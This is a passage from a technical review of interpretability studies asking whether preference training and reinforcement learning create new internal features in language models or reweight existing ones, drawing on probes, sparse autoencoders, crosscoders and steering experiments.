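DPO lowered toxicity to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. The toxic vectors kept almost the same directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, but their neurons became less active because many small changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activation vector. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons in the DPO model by ten, toxicity went back up to 0.458, so DPO had bypassed the mechanism for producing toxic text without removing it.

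This is evidence for reweighting, but the training data made that result likely. The preferred answers were GPT-2's most probable continuations. The researchers produced the rejected answers by pushing GPT-2's activations towards toxicity with the same probe they had used to find the toxic neurons. The model only had to learn to avoid a direction it already had, which doesn't require a new feature.

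Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL term in the objective keeps the changes small and spread out, but they did not vary beta to test this. A later comparison of weights by Mukherjee and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it, since DPO on unfamiliar text changed nearly all the weights.

In a follow-up co-written by Lee, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) revised the explanation. They trained GPT-2 medium and three larger pretrained models, again using only DPO. They then set only the toxic neurons in each pretrained model to their average activations after DPO. If lower activation of toxic neurons were the main cause, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect. Setting the 256 most toxic neurons this way reproduced 24 percent of the effect in GPT-2 medium, 17 percent in Mistral 7B, 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 percent in Gemma 2 2B.

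The rest of the effect was spread thinly over the other neurons. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation times the part of its output vector that lies along the toxic direction. The activation can be positive or slightly negative, and the output vector can point towards the toxic direction or away from it, so there are four ways to reduce toxicity. The table illustrates them with invented numbers.

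| Output vector along toxic direction | Activation before → after DPO | Contribution to toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| +0.5 | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.05 → −0.06 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 → 1.02 | −0.50 → −0.51 |
| −0.5 | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

Each change is tiny, but about 240,000 neurons in Llama moved in one of these ways. Across the four models, 52 to 58 percent of neurons moved away from toxicity and the rest moved towards it, so the net effect is what remained after many of the changes cancelled out.

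When Yang and colleagues set only the helpful neurons to their post-DPO activations, toxicity fell more than under DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two. This follows partly from how they chose the neurons, because they selected ones whose activations had shifted in the direction that reduces toxicity. In a more convincing test, which needed no training, they changed the activations of 55 percent of Llama's neurons by 1 percent each, up or down depending on how the neuron's output vector aligned with the probe. Toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.241, the same as with DPO, although the model reproduced Wikipedia sentences a little less accurately. Small adjustments to existing neurons are therefore enough to produce this reduction in toxicity.

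Both papers measured everything along the direction of a probe trained on the original model. If DPO had also created a detector for, say, prompts that invite an insult, these measurements would not have separated its effects from the other small shifts.

### PPO, GRPO and what a reward model needs

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, tested six preference methods, including DPO and two RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO. They started from three small models that their developers had already post-trained, so the models they compared differ only in the additional preference training. They trained small additions to the attention weights and left every MLP neuron's weights unchanged, which limits the training's ability to create new features.

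For each model, they trained linear probes to predict which of two answers the dataset labelled as better. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, in percent.

| Starting model | Before | After PPO | After GRPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.6 | 76.6 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84.4 | 84.7 | 94.6 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 89.0 | 89.0 | 94.8 | 84.7 |

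PPO's features may have stayed stable because of its KL penalty (β = 0.05), which GRPO lacked, but the two runs also had different learning rates and batch sizes. PPO also barely changed behaviour. No model's average on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored out of 10, moved by more than 0.1, so the result doesn't show whether features would survive RL that changes behaviour more. The rise under GRPO is also hard to interpret, because better separation along a line could come from amplifying an old feature or adding a new one.

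The paper's crosscoders don't settle this. About 95 percent of their latents were dead. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, the cut-off for calling a latent specific to the tuned model was a 50 percent share of the latent's total decoder length. A latent that both models use equally also has a 50 percent share.

The "before" column is more useful, because it bears on whether reward models need features of their own. A reward model computes its score from the last activation x as r = w·x, so under the Bradley–Terry model the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

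σ(w·(x₁ − x₂))

Sinha and colleagues fitted their probes to this same difference, x₁ − x₂. Each probe is therefore a simple reward model built on a frozen network, although it uses the best layer instead of the last one. It uses only features the starting model already had, yet it identifies the preferred answer 77 to 89 percent of the time.

So most of what a reward model needs for this dataset was already readable before the preference step. The remaining errors could come from inconsistent labels, or from distinctions that a fully trained reward model would have to build. Comparing a reward model with the SFT model it was copied from could show which, using the same controls as for any other claim that a feature is new. Even if reward models do build new features, the model trained with RL receives only their scores, not their activations, so it would have to develop those features itself.

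### From pretrained model to chat model

If preference training mostly reuses old features, an SAE trained before it should still work afterwards. Sinha and colleagues applied each starting model's SAE to its tuned versions, and the latent with the highest average activation stayed the same in all 18 tuned models. This is a lenient test, since training would probably remove that latent last. A stricter test would check where the old SAE's reconstruction error rises.

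The gap between a pretrained model and a chat model is larger. Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder on the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and Minder and colleagues later reanalysed that crosscoder. Of its 16,384 latents, 14,652 had similar decoder lengths in both models and 265 appeared specific to the chat model. A dictionary from the pretrained model should therefore cover much of what the chat model represents, although similar lengths don't guarantee similar directions. Kissane and colleagues left out the chat template, the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A pretrained model is unlikely to represent these tokens in detail, so an SAE trained on it is most likely to fail on them.

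Minder and colleagues included the template when they trained their own crosscoders on three pairs of models. The models in each pair differ by both SFT and preference training. Gemma's preference training was RLHF, while the Llama models had DPO and rejection sampling, so only the Gemma pair involves RL. In rejection sampling, developers fine-tune a model on the best of several sampled answers. The table shows how many latents had a relative decoder norm of at least 0.9, and how many of those were also present in the pretrained model, according to latent scaling.

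| Pair (pretrained and chat) | L1 crosscoder | False | BatchTopK crosscoder | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |

With the better crosscoder, 133 of the 73,728 latents for Gemma remain, or about 0.2 percent. That number depends heavily on the cut-off. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in the same crosscoder, 301 were less than 20 percent as strong in the pretrained model as in the chat model, and 979 were less than 40 percent as strong.

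Many of the chat-specific latents concern how an assistant should respond. Several relate to refusal but have different triggers. One activates on requests for harmful instructions, while another activates when a user expresses dislike of French people but not when a user asks about building a bomb. Others activate on jokes, requests for a summary or a particular length, missing information, and false statements by the user. One activates strongly when a user asks Gemma "When were you scared?" but only weakly for "When are people scared?"

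About 40 percent of the chat-specific latents are active mainly on template tokens. To see how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's later layers on its own activations for template tokens and the pretrained model's activations for all other tokens. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of their candidate latents.

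Many of the features specific to the chat model thus seem to represent the conversation and the model's role in it. Such features could be entirely new without contradicting porby's conjecture, which concerns distinctions that affect capability. The latent for false statements is harder to reconcile with the conjecture, because detecting a user's mistake requires knowledge. A probe on the pretrained model could show whether it already detected such mistakes without acting on them.

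Some chat-specific latents seem to be existing features that post-training made active in different contexts. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a latent specific to the chat model and one specific to the pretrained model had nearly the same direction. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts.

### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

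Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, asked whether post-training removes a model's representation of political sides or only stops the model from taking a side. Tam compared the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B with the chat version, which was trained further with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO.

In earlier work, Tam trained probes on the chat model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, the probe gave a randomly chosen Republican tweet a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5 percent of the time. For the new study, Tam gave both models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would", and measured how far each model's layer-18 activations lay along the probe's direction.

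The pretrained model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.235. The chat model's scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the variance was about eleven times smaller. The texts changed similarly. The pretrained model wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people", while the chat model described the proposal neutrally.

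Tam also trained an SAE on the tweets and found five latents with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These were active on a few of the 84 prompts in the pretrained model and on none in the chat model. The latent that contributed most to the chat model's scores was usually one for formal text with numbered points and cited sources. It leaned Republican only because Republicans in the tweet data wrote in that style more often.

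The probe worked on the tweets, so the chat model can still distinguish the two sides. It is less clear that the direction survived from pretraining, because Tam fitted the probe only to the chat model and warns that the pretrained model's scores may not measure partisanship. Steering provides better evidence. When Tam added the anti-Biden latent's direction, the pretrained model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model still described them neutrally. The pretrained model's later layers could evidently use at least some of these directions.

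The chat template might explain part of the compression. If the chat model received its prompts inside a template and the activation came from the last token, that token was the same for all 84 prompts. In the pretrained model, it would have been the last word of each sentence. Activations on identical tokens tend to be more alike, regardless of how training affected the model's politics. A test could avoid this problem by giving both models the same tweets without a template and comparing the spread of their scores.

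Post-training seems to have made the output much less sensitive to the partisan direction without severing the causal path between them. Tam concludes that the path was severed, but this is too strong, because Tam's earlier experiments had reversed the chat model's stance on some prompts by pushing its activations along the full probe direction. Of the five possibilities for a feature, this resembles a change in how later layers use it, combined with weaker activation on prompts that invite an opinion.

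### Preference training through existing latents

One can also ask how much of preference training is possible with existing latents alone. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, froze the chat version of Gemma 2 2B along with an SAE for one of its middle layers. They trained only an adapter, a single layer of weights that reads the activation x and chooses a strength vᵢ for each SAE latent. The model then continues with

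x + Σ vᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. They call the method feature steering with reinforcement learning, but they trained the adapter with SimPO, which uses fixed preference pairs and has no reference model. It therefore involved neither sampling from the model during training nor a KL penalty.

For comparison, they also trained all the weights of the same chat model with SimPO. The final preference loss was 2.73 for the adapter and 2.19 for full training. The benchmark scores below, in percent, allow a rough estimate of how much of full training's effect the adapter reproduced.

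| Benchmark | Before | Adapter | Full training | Adapter's share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 30.1 | 38.1 | 50.3 | 40% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 55.8 | 58.5 | 61.4 | 49% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.2 | 30.4 | 4.4 | 47% |

By this measure, the adapter reproduced between 40% and 50% of the change, including the decline in math performance. The rest doesn't necessarily come from new features, because the adapter acts at only one layer, while full training can change every layer.

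The part that the adapter reproduced may not come from old features either. The dictionary has about 65,000 directions, far more than the activation has dimensions, and the adapter used about 930 of them at a time. Sums of that many directions can point almost anywhere, including where the model had no feature. The adapter also has its own trained weights that determine when it adds each direction, so it could learn a distinction that the frozen model doesn't make. This would be a much stronger test of reweighting if the adapter could use only a few directions per token and the model's existing features determined which ones.

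Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the latents by their descriptions. The adapter raised the share of active latents related to style and formatting by 2 to 4 percent, for example from 24.4 to 25.1 percent of the total. This fits Tam's finding that a latent for formal layout was prominent in a chat model. The adapter also lowered the share related to topics such as honesty and safety by 5 to 11 percent, though this result is less certain because the language model's sorting of those latents agreed only moderately with human judgement. The adapter can't suppress a latent directly, since vᵢ is never negative, so the lower share means only that it added other latents more often.

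### Suppressed or deleted?

A list of active latents omits both features that training has deleted and features that are only inactive on the text being tested. To tell them apart, researchers first need text that should activate the feature. The five political latents in Llama's chat version did not activate on 84 neutral openings, but this is little evidence about whether they would activate on a partisan speech.

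If the feature stays inactive even there, it may have rotated. New probes trained on every layer of the tuned model would detect this. DPO lowered the accuracy of Sinha and colleagues' preference probe on Llama from 84.4 to 80.3 percent, which made the distinction somewhat harder to read, but accuracy was still far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. There is good evidence that the model has lost the distinction in linear form only if new probes fail at every layer on text where they succeed with the starting model. A more complex probe might still recover it.

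Another approach is to try to bring the behaviour back with an intervention too simple to teach it. The experiment with seven neurons is persuasive because multiplying their input weights by ten can't teach a model which words are insults, so the DPO model must have kept that knowledge. A failed attempt would have proved much less, because the feature might have depended on other neurons.

Retraining is a weaker test of whether tuning suppressed a feature or deleted it. Lee and colleagues cite research in which as few as 100 examples undid a chat model's safety training. Such a fast recovery suggests that the safety training only suppressed the old behaviour, but a capable model might also learn a new behaviour from 100 examples. The missing control is a similar model that never had the feature. If the tuned model learns the behaviour no faster than this control, it becomes plausible that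 tuning deleted the feature.

Preference training also puts little pressure on a model to delete such features. It penalises writing insults, but the model must still recognise users' insults, so features that help with this remain useful. A feature that is never active during training may survive too, as in the toy model by Masip and colleagues.

The most likely case of a feature being lost in these studies involves ORPO, a preference method without a reference model. When Sinha and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the latent they were tracking became much weaker, and the model's average MT-Bench score fell from 6.33 to 2.12. Their learning rate was ten times the one they used for DPO, which may explain these declines better than the missing reference model. They did not try to restore the latent's activity, so the underlying feature could still be intact.

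## What does RL on checkable answers do to features?

Preference training mostly rewards the style of a response, so it does little to push a model to compute anything new. RL with verifiable rewards instead rewards correct answers, which may depend on calculations the model couldn't do reliably before. If RL creates capability-relevant features at all, it should do so here. Most of the evidence so far suggests that RL reuses existing features, but each of the main studies could plausibly have missed a new one.

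### Few latents belong only to the RL model

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* compares RL with SFT under nearly matched conditions. The researchers trained two copies of each of two pretrained models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy using GRPO, with a reward for a correct final answer, and the other using SFT on correct solutions from a larger Qwen model. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

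| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B before | SFT | RL | Qwen2.5-7B before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ (school science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |

Both SFT and RL made the models better at mathematics, but SFT often made them worse at other subjects. To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each pretrained model and its tuned versions. After SFT, many latents had a relative norm above 0.8, meaning they were largely specific to the tuned model, and many others had one close to 0. After RL, few latents had norms near either end of the range. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed the same contrast.

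Latents in separately trained crosscoders do not correspond to each other, so the researchers also trained one crosscoder on the pretrained, SFT and RL models together. Each latent has one decoder vector per model, and the vectors' lengths indicate which model uses the latent most. Each model's share of a latent is its vector's length divided by the total, so lengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 give shares of 25, 25 and 50 percent. Far fewer latents belonged mainly to the RL model than to the SFT model.

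These crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which can make an old feature look new, and the researchers did not check the extreme latents with latent scaling. This fault should inflate the counts for both methods, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either count. But SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high as RL did, which could explain part of the difference. The choice of layer matters too, because in another model RL changed the middle layers least.

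The researchers also trained a separate crosscoder at each of five checkpoints and listed the 50 latents most specific to the tuned model. The SFT list stayed much the same from early in training, while the RL list changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until near the end. They conclude that RL keeps reorganising features. However, they do not say how they matched latents across these crosscoders, although they explain that latent 2026 in one need not be latent 2026 in another. If RL creates hardly any specific latents, small chance differences determine most of the top 50, so the list would change even with perfect matching and no change in the model's features.

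### Gains on questions chosen for their gains

RL on mathematics also improved some answers in other subjects, and the researchers looked for latents that might explain this. For each of five question-answering benchmarks, they collected the questions the pretrained model got wrong and the RL model got right. They kept the latents that were clearly stronger in the RL model at the last token of these questions. Fifty latents met this standard on all five benchmarks for the Qwen3 model, and 16 did for Qwen2.5.

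Setting these latents to zero made the RL models fail 14 to 46 percent of the collected questions. Setting them to a high fixed strength in the pretrained models made those models answer 12.5 to 56 percent correctly. The researchers infer that the pretrained models already had the knowledge and circuitry and lacked only a signal to activate them.

The choice of questions weakens this inference. Before any intervention, the pretrained model gets all of them wrong and the RL model gets all of them right, so a disturbance can only raise the pretrained model's score and lower the RL model's. Making the pretrained model guess at random would raise its score on four-option questions to about 25 percent. The table compares the reported gains with guessing, including on LogiQA and PIQA, two benchmarks that the researchers had not used to choose the latents.

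| Benchmark | Expected from guessing | Gain, Qwen3-4B | Gain, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 36.0% | 24.4% |
| HeadQA | 20–25% | 21.2% | 14.3% |
| SciQ | 25% | 38.0% | 55.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| LogiQA | 25% | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| PIQA | 50% | 28.2% | 32.9% |

About half of these gains are no larger than guessing would produce. The gains on SciQ and ARC-Challenge are larger and may reflect a real effect. The paper does not report two controls that would help settle this: the same intervention with randomly chosen latents, and accuracy on the whole benchmark, including questions the pretrained model already got right.

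The researchers' measure of latent strength could also mislead. A crosscoder's encoder adds up contributions from both models, but they ran it on one model at a time. Suppose both models represent a feature with strength 1, and the encoder takes 0.7 of the latent's strength from the RL model and 0.3 from the pretrained one. Encoding the models separately gives 0.7 and 0.3, so the latent seems to have grown by 0.4 although the feature is the same. This false growth would appear on every benchmark, which might help explain why the lists of latents for some pairs of benchmarks overlapped by more than 80 percent.

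RL may also have improved Qwen3-4B less than its scores suggest. Before RL, it scored 20.1 percent on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing would give on five-option questions, while the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6 percent. Qwen3-4B probably scored so low because it had trouble with the answer format. After RL, its score rose to 50.5 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B, which had no such trouble, fell slightly to 76.1 percent.

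### Layout changes first

Du and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics, using a single SAE for all 13 checkpoints. Only about ten latents changed much, and they changed gradually. The change was largest near the output, where the biggest drift in average strength was 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer they studied, compared with 0.013 at layers 6 and 13. They also report drifts of up to 0.81 for individual latents without explaining the different scale, so the comparison between layers is more informative than the absolute numbers.

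The latents that grew were active on arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that shrank were active on connecting phrases and on the people, objects and units in a problem. Two simpler RL algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO, produced broadly similar changes. But when Du and colleagues trained other kinds of SAE on the same activations, the most amplified directions had a best-match cosine similarity of only about 0.30. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the identity of any one latent.

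The reward made this pattern likely because it required a correct answer inside an answer tag or a box. Before RL, the model reached the right answer on 27.5 percent of the test problems but used the required wrapper only 9.2 percent of the time, and its strict score was 5 percent. Learning only to use the wrapper could have raised the strict score to 27.5 percent, more than the 17.5 percent achieved with RL.

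Du and colleagues added the amplified latents' directions to the untrained model's activations at layer 27 to test whether those latents caused the improvement. The table gives the results in percent. The lenient score ignores the wrapper.

| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Wrapper used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Steered, strength 5 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| Steered, strength 10 | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
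| Steered, strength 15 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| After RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

At the best strength, steering matched RL on all three measures, and random directions had no comparable effect. The confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems, so the strict scores correspond to 6 correct answers before RL, 23 with the best steering and 21 after RL. Du and colleagues report that steering recovered around 80 percent of RL's gain, but by these numbers it recovered slightly more than the full gain. The lenient score rose by only four problems after RL, so there was hardly any improvement in mathematics in this run for a new feature to explain.

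A simpler experiment gives better evidence that the model already had most of the ability. In a separate evaluation, the model before RL solved 39.6 percent of GSM8K problems without examples and 74.8 percent with a few worked examples in the prompt, close to the RL model's 76.0 percent without examples. A prompt changes no weights, so the examples cannot have added a new feature to the network. On the harder MATH-500, they raised the score from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, well short of the RL model's 61.4 percent. The examples may have been a poor fit for these problems, since they lowered the RL model's score to 45.0 percent. Still, the remaining gap could reflect something that RL added.

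Du and colleagues also tested another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 29 GSM8K problems that it failed before RL and solved afterwards. It failed them when it generated the most probable token at each step. When they instead sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model before RL, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5 percent of the samples were correct.

### What longer training adds

The first run appeared to plateau only because its learning rate was falling. When Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, the model came to use the wrapper 98.3 percent of the time. Its lenient score reached 40.8 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the untrained model. If the test again had 120 problems, which would fit all the reported scores, correct answers rose from 36 to 49.

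They regard this as a modest gain in reasoning. Some of it may still come from formatting, because the lenient grader looks for a boxed or tagged answer and otherwise takes the last number in the text. If a model correctly finds that Billy sold 7 DVDs and then mentions 3 customers, the grader takes 3 as the answer. A model that always boxes or tags its answer avoids such errors without being better at mathematics.

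Removing the arithmetic latents that the RL model depends on lowered its lenient score from 35.8 to 24.2 percent on GSM8K and from 20.8 to 11.7 percent on MATH-500, but had almost no effect on general knowledge or on a test of logical deduction. Holding these latents at a fixed strength in the model before RL recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that RL had gained.

These latents are unlikely to be new. Du and colleagues chose them partly for their high activity in the untrained model's own rare correct solutions, so the untrained model must already have used them. RL changed how long they stay active. In the untrained model they gradually fade during a solution, while in the RL model they remain active throughout. Du and colleagues did not identify the mechanism that keeps the latents active. It might be an existing feature with more influence, a change in many weights at once,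 or a new feature that tracks whether the calculation is finished.

Their SAE could easily have missed such a feature. It left 52 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained before RL and 54 percent after. It was also trained only on activations from the ends of prompts, before the model had written any of the solution.

A further run is relevant to the other half of porby's conjecture, that RL may collapse features. The model's answers to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learned to give only the tagged final answer. On other benchmarks, it still wrote solutions of normal length, and the arithmetic latents stayed stable. A researcher who looked only at the training problems might have concluded that the features for working through a problem had disappeared.

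### Rebuilding the trained model from the pretrained one

Another approach, which Venhoff and colleagues call constructive model diffing, is to measure how much of a trained model's performance the pretrained model can reach with a little steering. They separate reasoning into mechanisms, such as checking a result, and heuristics for when to use them. If RL only teaches the heuristics, the pretrained model should perform almost as well as the trained one when something else selects which mechanism to use and when.

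They first had the trained model solve thousands of problems and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then used an SAE with only 5 to 15 latents to sort the sentences into categories. One model's categories included "Applying Known Formulas" and "Stating Intermediate Results".

Next, they looked for a way to make the pretrained model produce each kind of step. They ran the pretrained model on the trained model's solutions and found the places where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. For each kind of step, they optimised one vector to add to the pretrained model's activations, making the trained model's token more likely. A small extra network set the strength of the vector at each position.

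The two models then ran together on new problems. Suppose the pretrained model has written "So the total is 45." and would continue with "The answer", while the trained model would continue with "Let me check". Because the continuations differ, the SAE assigns the trained model's activation to the category for checking results. The system adds that category's vector to the pretrained model, which then generates the next token itself. When the continuations match, the system does not steer the pretrained model.

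Venhoff and colleagues measured the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − pretrained) / (trained − pretrained)

The RL models come from *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, in which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models directly from pretrained Qwen2.5 models, using PPO and a reward for correct answers. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were trained with SFT on a stronger model's solutions, and QwQ-32B was trained with SFT followed by RL. The last column covers 1,000 more competition problems from the same source as MATH500.

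| Trained model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | SFT | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| R1-Distill 8B | SFT | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
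| R1-Distill 14B | SFT | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B | SFT | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

The average is 76 percent for the RL models and 11 percent for the other five. The most informative comparison is among the three 32-billion-parameter models, which were all trained from Qwen2.5-32B and had similar gaps to close. The pretrained model scored about 61 percent on MATH500. Steering raised this to 81.8 percent with the RL model as guide, but only to 66.4 percent with the distilled one.

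Steering affected only 5 to 12 percent of tokens for the RL pairs. With the full method, recovery on GSM8K and MATH500 averaged about 77 percent for both the 1.5B and the 32B RL models. Choosing categories at random reduced it to between 20 and 28 percent, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the pretrained model alone. The pretrained model can therefore carry out many of these reasoning steps if something triggers them.

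The hybrids closed 76 percent of the gap on average, but the 7B and 32B hybrids closed only about half of it on the two sets of competition problems. RL improved the 32B model by 35 and 30 percentage points on these sets, the largest gains in the comparison, so new features would have had the most improvement to explain there. Steering with so few vectors may be too crude to recover the other half of the gap, but some of that half could also come from abilities that the pretrained model lacked.

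A bigger difficulty is that the trained model still processes every step of the solution and determines when to intervene. If RL had created the feature "this step contains an error", the trained model would use it to trigger checking at the right moment, and the hybrid would benefit. Venhoff and colleagues would then count the improvement as evidence that the model learned only when to reason from RL. But recognizing when a step needs checking involves a distinction that matters for capability, which is the kind of thing porby's conjecture is about.

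The researchers argue that a few vectors on a few tokens cannot carry enough information to reveal the answers, but a rough count makes this less certain. With 15 categories and 30 steered tokens in a 500-token solution, the choice of categories can carry about 117 bits and the choice of positions another 160. The answer to a school mathematics problem needs perhaps 10 bits. The hybrid is unlikely to use these choices as a code, but information could leak in a simpler way. The trained model will often predict a different token just where the pretrained model is about to make a mistake, and steering there might be enough to change the pretrained model's output. When the researchers steered at random positions instead, recovery fell to 28 percent for the 32B model and to −8 percent for the 1.5B model.

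A linear probe on the pretrained model's activations could test this directly. If the probe can predict when the trained model will call for checking, those activations already contained the information. If it can't, the heuristic may rely on a feature that RL created.

### An old direction with a new use

The low recovery for distilled models does not show that they have new features either. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". It compares the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same model after distillation.

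The pretrained and distilled models read the same solutions, written by the distilled model. For each model, the researchers averaged the layer 10 activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracked, then subtracted the average over comparable positions in all the text. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the pretrained model had no such effect.

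The direction was therefore present before distillation, but later layers did not use it to start backtracking. This closely resembles training that changes how a feature is used without changing the feature itself. Steering the pretrained model can also fail even when it has the relevant direction, because its later layers may not respond. Venhoff and colleagues write in a plain-language summary that imitation had taught the distilled models "genuinely new skills". The skills may be new, but they could still depend on old features.

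The evidence from backtracking is also limited. The direction was active in many contexts and did not reliably predict where the model would backtrack. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" somewhat more often. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that contribute to backtracking, and they present their result mainly as proof that such a signal can exist before training.

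In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in the same pair of models. They trained a crosscoder on layer 15 and estimated how much each of its 32,768 latents raised or lowered the probability of "wait". Both models shared many of the 50 latents that raised it most and many of the 50 that lowered it most. Others appeared specific to the distilled model, especially among those that lowered it. Steering with some of these latents made the model start again, express doubt or move towards a conclusion. But this crosscoder also used an L1 penalty, and Troitskii and colleagues warn that it separates shared from specific latents imperfectly.

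Both studies examine distillation, so they cannot show what RL does to backtracking. But they suggest that inferring a new feature from a new behaviour is risky, even when the behaviour is conspicuous.

### Attention heads that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that training produces new components for reasoning. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that collect information from earlier tokens and pass it to the current one. They traced the circuit of heads that mattered for an answer before and after training. They called a head "emergent" if it was in the tuned model's circuit but not in the starting model's.

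The method scores each connection between components by multiplying the difference in activations between two versions of a text by an estimate of that difference's effect on the output. It keeps the connections with the highest scores. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, SFT on mathematics produced many emergent heads, about half of them within 100 steps, and most lasted until the end of training. GRPO produced relatively few, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing knowledge and pathways.

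Calling a head "emergent" overstates what the method can show. Every head exists in the starting model, and it enters the circuit when its best connection score passes a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.1, a head whose best score rises from 0.09 to 0.11 is labelled emergent, and it leaves the circuit when the score falls back. Small fluctuations around the cut-off would look like GRPO adding heads to the circuit and later removing them.

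The circuits also came from different texts. The researchers used answers that began like "To determine the molecular…" for the starting model and openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for the tuned model. A head that responds to this conversational style could enter the tuned model's circuit even if training had not changed the head. Running both models on both kinds of text would separate the effect of training from the effect of style.

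One of their own experiments suggests that the GRPO heads already had some function before training. They took heads that emerged in the first 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K and halved their output in the starting model. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, fell from 13.3 to 3.3 percent, a loss of three problems. Its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 56 to 63 percent. Increasing the same heads' output by 30 percent also raised the MATH score, to 60 percent, so it's hard to say what the heads do.

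When Park and colleagues applied GRPO to a weaker model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, however, many more heads entered the circuit after step 500. These heads were spread over the early and middle layers, in a pattern closer to that of SFT. The researchers hypothesize that RL had to make broader changes because this model had less mathematical ability to draw on. The same doubts about cut-offs and texts apply here, but the hypothesis fits the idea that RL reuses features when the starting model has useful ones. It leaves open what happens when the model has none.

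### Almost no evidence about the KL penalty

porby's conjecture is about RL with a KL penalty, and these studies hardly test that condition. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* set the penalty's coefficient to zero, and the Open-Reasoner-Zero models had no penalty either. Du and colleagues do not state whether they used one. Park and colleagues list a learning rate and other settings for their GRPO runs, but no KL coefficient. In the two backtracking studies, the tuned model had learned by SFT, which has no such penalty.

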